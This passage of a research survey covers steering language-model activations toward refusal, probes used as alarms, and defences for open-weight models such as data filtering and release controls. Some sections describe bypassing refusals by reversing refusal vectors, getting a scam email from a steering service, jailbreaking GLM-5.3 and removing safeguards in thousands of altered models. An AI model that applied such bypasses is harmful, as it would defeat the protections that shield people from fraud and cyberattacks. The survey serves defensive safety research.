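$$(4, 3) + (0,\ -7.2 + 7.2) = (4, 3)$$

$$(1, 2) + (0,\ -1.8 + 4.8) = (1, 5)$$

The harmless activation stays where it was, and the harmful one moves by exactly the refusal vector.

The example also shows two weaknesses of making the push proportional to the component along *n*. A harmful request whose activation lies close to the harmless line is barely pushed, and one whose activation lies on the other side of the line is pushed in the wrong direction. The activation (3, 1) has a component of -1, so it moves to (3, -2), away from refusal. The regression corrects this only for the kinds of harmful request in its training data.

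In a real model, activations on harmless requests vary at least slightly in nearly every direction, which would leave almost no directions for $\Delta$ to use. Sheng and colleagues therefore treat the directions with the least variation as if they had none. As a result, the push on harmless requests is small instead of exactly zero.

They tested the method with seven kinds of jailbreak. The table shows percentages before and after steering.

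| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmful compliance under jailbreaks | 52.0 → 8.1 | 79.4 → 2.7 | 75.3 → 1.8 |
| Suspicious-looking harmless requests answered | 92.4 → 91.2 | 97.2 → 95.6 | 82.0 → 79.2 |
| School mathematics | 81 → 84 | 96 → 95 | 79 → 79 |

Adding the refusal vector to every request stopped almost all the jailbreaks, but Gemma then answered only 6 per cent of the harmless requests and solved none of the mathematics problems. AlphaSteer keeps most of the protection and avoids nearly all of this damage.

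Its worst result was on harmful requests written in cipher, of which Llama refused only 63 per cent. The constant refusal vector stopped all of them, so the vector was strong enough, but the matrix evidently failed to produce it for some of these unusual inputs. Sheng and colleagues say they don't know how well the method works on larger models or on reasoning models.

### Suppressing the harmful answer as well

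Pushing towards refusal may not be enough if the request also strongly pushes the model to answer. *REINS* (Ding, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied harmful requests disguised as ordinary tasks, such as fiction or security work. For each request, its method first has the unsteered model begin an answer that the user never sees. It then estimates which SAE features support that opening and sets them to zero while the model writes its actual reply. It also strengthens a fixed set of refusal features for the first few tokens.

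Suppression alone turned many harmful answers into harmless but evasive ones. Many answers remained harmful when refusal was strengthened without suppression. An optional gate applies the steering only if the features active on the prompt closely enough match the average difference between harmful and harmless prompts.

The main tests used Qwen3.5-4B-Base, a pretrained model that its developers had not yet turned into a chat assistant.

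| | Unsteered | Steered | Steered with gate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Disguised harmful requests answered | 90.3% | 26.3% | 26.7% |
| Similar harmless requests refused | 3.7% | 22.3% | 4.7% |
| Knowledge and reasoning (MMLU-Pro) | 50.0% | 45.4% | 49.9% |
| Conversation rating out of 10 | 7.25 | 3.15 | 7.22 |

The unsteered rate is high because the team revised the requests until this model answered most of them. With two other judge models, the steered rate was 25.3 and 20.0 per cent, so the improvement doesn't depend on one judge. Without the gate, the multiple-choice score fell by less than 5 points while the quality of free conversation fell by more than half, which shows that multiple-choice tests can miss a large loss in conversation quality.

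These results mostly show that steering can produce refusals in a model that seldom refuses. On Gemma 3 1B, the only chat model the team steered, harmful compliance fell from 82.0 to 51.7 per cent, but the share of broken replies rose from 0.3 to 8.0 per cent. Ding and colleagues also report that O'Brien and colleagues' method left harmful compliance at 65 per cent, but this comparison is less informative than it looks because the version they tested suppresses the selected features instead of amplifying refusal features, as the original does.

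### Choosing features with fewer side effects

Conditional methods limit how often side effects occur. Another approach is to steer with a feature that has fewer side effects, such as O'Brien and colleagues' second-best feature. At the strong clamp, it made Phi-3 Mini refuse 79.1 per cent of harmful requests, fewer than the best feature did, but only 19.5 per cent of harmless ones. The mathematics score stayed at 76.9 per cent, whereas the best feature lowered it to 35.6.

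The team found this out by steering with each feature. The attempt to predict side effects beforehand in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) rests on the idea that a gentle push of size $\alpha$ along a feature's direction *d* changes a later feature *j* by about

$$\alpha\,(g_j \cdot d)$$

where $g_j$ is the direction in which feature *j* rises fastest. A direction that overlaps with many others should therefore disturb many features. Duan measured properties such as how closely a feature's direction resembles its neighbours', for 300 features in each of four models. He then compared predictions from these properties with the number of later features that steering actually disturbed, relative to its effect on the output.

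Before this adjustment for the size of the effect, the predicted and actual numbers had rank correlations of 0.38 to 0.63. In Llama 3.1 8B, the features Duan predicted to be clean disturbed about a quarter fewer later features than those he predicted to be messy, for the same effect. In Gemma 2 2B, the difference was only 4 per cent. The experiments used Wikipedia text and didn't measure harmful compliance, over-refusal or test scores. For now, such predictions could shorten a list of candidate features, but an operator would still have to test the remaining ones on real requests.

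*Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (Morise, 2026) builds a limit on side effects into the steering vector by excluding features that would move the model's pattern of active features too far from that of a reference set of texts. The method made Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B write particular kinds of discussion question, but stronger steering still made the text less fluent.

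### The same controls in reverse

Anyone who can steer a model towards refusing can also steer it away from refusing. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) evaluates refusal vectors with both signs, one to induce refusals and the other to bypass them. Lee and colleagues removed refusals for selected categories of request by reversing the refusal vector, and Sheng and colleagues warn that someone could fit their matrix to a reversed vector. A programmer could also get the sign wrong by mistake, and a safeguard meant to strengthen refusals would then weaken them.

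If a company keeps its model private, only people who can change the software that runs it can steer it toward harmful behavior. Protective steering is normally a separate step in that software, so someone who obtains a copy of the model can run it without the protection. Operators who also steer for other purposes need to test the two kinds of steering together, because steering for a harmless purpose can weaken refusals.

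### Steering or an alarm?

An operator can also read the activations without changing them. A *probe* is a small classifier trained on activations from labelled examples. In its simplest form, it computes

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot x + b)}}$$

where *w* and *b* are learned, and raises an alarm if *p* exceeds a threshold. The operator can then block the reply, send a standard refusal, or pass the conversation to a person. The detectors in conditional steering and REINS work on a similar principle, so an operator could use either of them as an alarm by leaving out the steering.

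A probe doesn't change the model's computation, so it can't make the model worse at mathematics or turn a bad answer into a good one. Its value depends on how accurate it is and on what happens after it raises an alarm.

Because most requests are harmless, even a low false-alarm rate can make most alarms false. REINS's gate opened on 99.3 per cent of harmful test prompts and 3.5 per cent of harmless ones. If 100 of every 100,000 requests to a service were harmful, an alarm with these error rates would catch about 99 of them but also go off for about 3,500 harmless requests. Only about 3 per cent of alarms would be real. The false-alarm rate might be lower in practice, since some of the harmless test prompts closely resembled harmful ones. But a person could hardly review every alarm, and blocking every flagged request would annoy many users.

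Steering has an advantage over blocking when the gate opens for a harmless prompt. On the 300 harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones, REINS's gate opened for 13, but the model refused only three more prompts than it had without steering. Blocking could have refused all 13. Some of the steered replies may have been poor, given how far constant steering lowered the conversation rating. Steering has no such advantage on requests that really are harmful. In O'Brien and colleagues' conditional experiment, refusing everything the classifier flagged would have stopped at least as many harmful requests as steering did.

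It would therefore be sensible to block requests when the detector is confident and steer when it is unsure. O'Brien and colleagues suggest steering in unsure cases, though they didn't test it. Neither blocking nor steering helps if the detector misses a harmful request, and a good disguise can make such a request look harmless in the model's activations as well as in its wording. A detector that also checks the answer as it is written could still catch the harm, because *Any-Depth Alignment* found that harmful answers become easier to recognise as they get longer. REINS's gate, however, uses only the prompt.

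## Who can interfere with a model's features, and what protects public weights?

Protective steering and alarms work only while the company that set them up controls the model. A person's access to the model therefore determines what they can do to its features and which safeguards still apply.

### Four kinds of access

| Who | What they can change | Safeguards that still work |
|---|---|---|
| Chat user of a closed model | The text of the conversation | Refusals, outside filters, monitoring, bans, updates |
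| Customer of a steering service | The text, and activations along the directions on offer | Outside filters, monitoring, bans, updates, limits on steering |
| Insider or thief with the weights | Anything in their copy | Gaps in the model's knowledge, resistance to retraining |
| Anyone who downloads an open-weight model | Anything in their copy | The same, but no one can call the copies back |

A chat user can't steer the model and has to look for a prompt with a similar effect. If one works, the company can add a filter, ban the account or return to an older version of the model. OpenAI returned to an older version of GPT-4o in April 2025, after outside testers found that an update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that OpenAI can't do the same with gpt-oss-120b,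 an open-weight model with over 3 million downloads a month.

Refusals are less dependable on a service that offers steering. Korznikov and colleagues obtained a scam email from such a service by strengthening a brand-identity feature. But the provider still sees every request and reply, and a filter that checks only the finished text works the same way whether a prompt or a steering vector produced the text. A filter that reads activations may be less reliable, because steering changes them. Services that let customers retrain a closed model carry a similar risk, and researchers have undone safeguards that way in several studies.

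Someone who steals a model's weights can do everything with them that someone who downloads an open model can. Fewer people have the stolen copy, but the model may be more capable than any public one. An insider who steers the model on the company's own computers is in a weaker position than a thief, because colleagues may notice the change and reverse it.

### How common are altered models?

*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a survey by the security firm 10a Labs, counted 3,471 original models published between January 2024 and March 2026 whose safeguards someone had deliberately removed. It also found 8,164 compressed copies, which are easier to run on ordinary computers. Deleting an original does little to restrict access because the copies remain available elsewhere. The totals are approximate because some of the online repositories counted may hold the same weights, and a language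 model sorted them.

People published about 89 altered originals a month until late 2025, and about 338 a month once software had automated most of the work. This weakens the reassurance in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, though they may still lack the incentive. Many of the altered models are also fairly weak, since 41 per cent of the entries in the survey have 3 to 8 billion parameters.

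There is less evidence about what people do with altered models. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications built around them, most commonly general chatbots, and classified 25 per cent as explicitly malicious, for purposes such as fraud or malware. That category is rather broad, since it also includes applications for content that exploits the missing safeguards, and a published application is not evidence that anyone has used it to commit a crime.

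The clearest documented harm comes from altered open-weight image generators, which, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. They show how much harm altering a model can do, but they are a different technology from the language models in the steering experiments.

### How far behind are open models?

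An altered model's abilities limit how dangerous it can be, so the gap between open and closed models matters. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares them on a general index of ability. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, had a score that a closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The comparison covers only publicly available closed models, so companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

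The lag in cyberattack skills is somewhat longer. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, put it at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a similar figure for GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. In newer AISI tests, reported in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a model whose weights came out in November performed about as well as a closed model from June. The gap has therefore stayed roughly the same while both open-weight and closed models have become much more capable.

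Making refusals harder to remove does little for a model that seldom refuses, and attackers hardly need to alter several leading open models. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated tests, using simple techniques that failed against protected Claude models. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but government testers report similar weaknesses in other models. AISI overcame DeepSeek V4-Pro's occasional refusals by asking again. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, found that the safeguards of the earlier GLM-5.2 allowed help with developing cyberattacks, though it called the model's overall performance on safeguards and security mixed.

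### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Steering can't extract knowledge that a model never acquired. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a developer could keep a model from learning dangerous information by filtering its pretraining data. The study used relatively harmless facts related to biological weapons as a stand-in for that information.

Their filter had two stages. The first searched each training document for key terms, which a language model had compiled from 24,453 biology papers. Any document with at least two of these terms went to a small classifier, which checked whether it was about the unwanted subject. More than 90 per cent of documents had fewer than two terms and skipped the classifier, so filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing used for training.

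The team trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. The strictest filter skipped the classifier and discarded every document that failed the word check, which removed about 8 per cent of the main training data and 9 per cent of the final-phase data. A milder filter used the classifier in the final phase and discarded about 5 per cent of that phase's data.

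On the usual multiple-choice test of the missing knowledge, always picking the longest answer scores 46 per cent, while random guessing would score 25. The team therefore kept 868 questions that other models couldn't guess from the options alone. For another 1,076, they left the options out of the prompt and compared the probabilities the model assigned to the answers. On these questions, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their general knowledge showed no clear decline.

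They then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on about 300 million tokens of relevant papers. The filtered models resisted this for up to 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as long as models whose safeguards were added only after pretraining. Further training on ordinary encyclopedia text didn't restore the knowledge either, although it quickly undid circuit breakers, the method that redirects activations during harmful answers.

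The closest test to steering is an attack on the activations. The researchers optimised disturbances to the activations that would make a model answer correctly. These worked surprisingly well on multiple-choice questions but not on questions without listed options. The researchers suspect that the disturbances made the models better at guessing between options, which could raise the score without recovering any knowledge.

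Filtering has two limits. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included a passage with the necessary facts, as it might if the model could search the web. Circuit breakers prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood retraining together with such a passage. Retraining was also fast, with 10,000 steps taking only about 17 hours on two data-centre processors. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues think collecting good training data would be harder for an attacker. The research dataset they used, along with its tests, had cost over $200,000 to create.

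### Finer filters and active suppression

Discarding whole documents wastes useful text, because a page about sport may contain one paragraph about medicine. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead, with medicine as the unwanted subject. In one version, the model minimises

$$L = -\sum_t (1-m_t)\,\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

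where $m_t$ is 1 if token $x_t$ is medical and 0 otherwise. The model still reads the medical tokens but gets no training in predicting them. In another version, a placeholder also replaces them, so the model never sees them at all. To label the tokens, the researchers used SAE features to train a cheap classifier, which is a protective use of the same tools that can make a model write unsafe code.

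They measured the effect as a loss of training efficiency. With placeholders, their largest model (1.8 billion parameters) predicted medical text only as well as a model trained on unfiltered data with about 1/7,000 of the compute. Discarding whole documents reduced efficiency by a factor of about 30. The effect grew with model size, which is encouraging, though the models were tiny by current standards. The 7,000-fold loss applies to pretraining, so an attacker wouldn't necessarily need 7,000 times as much retraining.

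Rathi and Radford found that models trained with token filtering learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered model did. Some earlier work had suggested the opposite, that a model must know about a harmful subject to learn to refuse questions about it.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered the pretraining data and also suppressed medical knowledge during training. Between ordinary training steps on the filtered data, they adjusted the parameters to make medical text less probable. To bring a billion-parameter model trained this way up to the unfiltered model's level, an attacker needed more than 20 times as much medical text as after filtering alone.

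Developers already filter the training data of some biological models. Evo 2's developers left out viruses that infect humans, animals and plants when they trained it to model DNA, according to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026). The evidence on filtering is less consistent for large language models. Casper and colleagues cite a test in which one form of filtering was ineffective for gpt-oss, and note that developers rarely publish enough detail to explain why results differ.

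### Why filtering suits weapons better than code

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues suggest that filtering training data works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not for tendencies such as toxicity or a willingness to help with harmful requests. A model can be rude, or agree to a request it should refuse, without knowing any rare facts. In some tests, models that another team trained on data without toxic text were easier to attack than models trained on unfiltered data.

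Knowledge of insecure code is common. Many beginners write database queries that allow SQL injection. A filter that removed every flawed program from the training data would have to find flaws that professional reviewers overlook. It would also have to remove the tutorials and bug reports that explain how to avoid those flaws. The resulting model could still make the same mistakes out of ignorance, as beginners do, and would be worse at spotting them in other people's code.

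Complete attack programs are less common and might be easier to leave out of the training data. But a model that can repair a flaw can also provide much of the information an attacker needs. Casper and colleagues treat hacking as an open problem for filtering because the skills for attack and defence are so closely connected.

### Safeguards built to resist retraining

A developer who has already trained a model on dangerous material can try to make the knowledge hard to recover. Some methods simulate an attack during training and adjust the parameters to make it less effective. Their inventors often report resistance to thousands of training examples, but Casper and colleagues find that even the best methods fail within several hundred training steps when other teams test them. Each method tends to train against a narrow range of attacks, and the methods that resist longer usually damage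 the model's general knowledge.

Defences of the refusal direction are no substitute for resistance to retraining. Muhamed and colleagues, for example, assume an attacker who doesn't retrain the model. Even resistance to thousands of retraining steps may have little practical value. Casper and colleagues estimate that retraining on that scale could take minutes and cost tens of dollars. Filtering the pretraining data gives better protection because the attacker has to supply the missing knowledge as well as the computing power.

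### Outside filters and gradual release

Filters that check requests and replies can stop a harmful answer even if steering has removed the model's refusals. Companies that host models rely heavily on these filters, although Rathi and Radford note that people have found easy ways past them. A company that hosts an open-weight model can filter its own service, but people who run the model on their own computers decide whether to use a filter.

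A developer can also delay release or limit who gets access. Anthropic first gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. About five months later, Fasano and colleagues judged that GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, was similarly good at building cyberattacks. The limited release gave defenders time to repair software, but it couldn't stop another company from publishing a comparable model.

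A company can release a model partially by keeping some layers on its own servers while customers run the rest. But this slows the model down, and attackers can easily reconstruct the hidden layers if the company withholds only a small part. Encryption that lets customers run a model without reading its parameters is so far practical only for models with tens of millions of parameters, according to Casper and colleagues.

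### Testing and rules before release

Testing an open model only in its original form reveals little about what people can do with it after altering it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) therefore says that a worst-case assessment has to include malicious retraining. Casper and colleagues would also test models against steering, parameter removal and other alterations, because a model that withstands one may not withstand another.

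Few developers report such tests. As far as Casper and colleagues know, gpt-oss is the only leading open-weight model whose developer published results from deliberately harmful retraining before release. Because there is no standard procedure, a developer can easily choose an attack that its safeguards happen to withstand.

Open models currently face less scrutiny under US policy than closed ones. In June 2026, President Trump signed an order that lets the government examine certain models up to 30 days before release. In August, the White House showed companies a framework for these voluntary tests. The framework exempts open models, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), citing people familiar with the plan, reports that the framework covers closed American models with the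 most advanced cyber skills. Open models might face review later if their abilities improve sharply.

This makes some sense because closed models usually reach a dangerous ability first. But if the review misses something, a company can still repair or withdraw a closed model, which it can't do with copies of an open model that people have already downloaded. Testing a closed model with its filters on also doesn't show what a similarly capable open model will do without them.

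The United States had not imposed a general ban on Chinese open-weight models by October 2026. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*, describes narrower measures, such as bans on government purchases. Export controls can't retrieve weights that are already public, so Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that the controls work only at certain chokepoints.

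### The case for and against open release

Open weights have benefits that access through a chat window doesn't. A hospital or a bank can run a model on its own computers without sending data to anyone, and no company can change or withdraw that model. Open models are also cheap. In AISI's tests, a long simulated cyberattack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with closed models of similar ability. The lower cost helps both defenders and attackers. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026), which argues for openness, gives the example of a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for Māori, a language with almost no commercial market.

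Open weights also help safety research. Most of the experiments on refusal directions and steering required researchers to download the models and change their activations. Without open weights, almost no one but the companies that sell the models could check how well safety training works.

The main argument for restricting model weights is that their release is irreversible. A developer has to anticipate every dangerous use and every method of alteration before publishing, including methods nobody has invented yet. Holding back a dangerous model for even a few months gives defenders time to prepare.

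How much a restriction achieves depends on what is already available. Withholding another small model would protect almost no one, because thousands of altered small models already circulate. Delaying the release of the first open model with a new dangerous ability would help far more, provided that defenders use the time and no competitor releases an equally capable model in the meantime.
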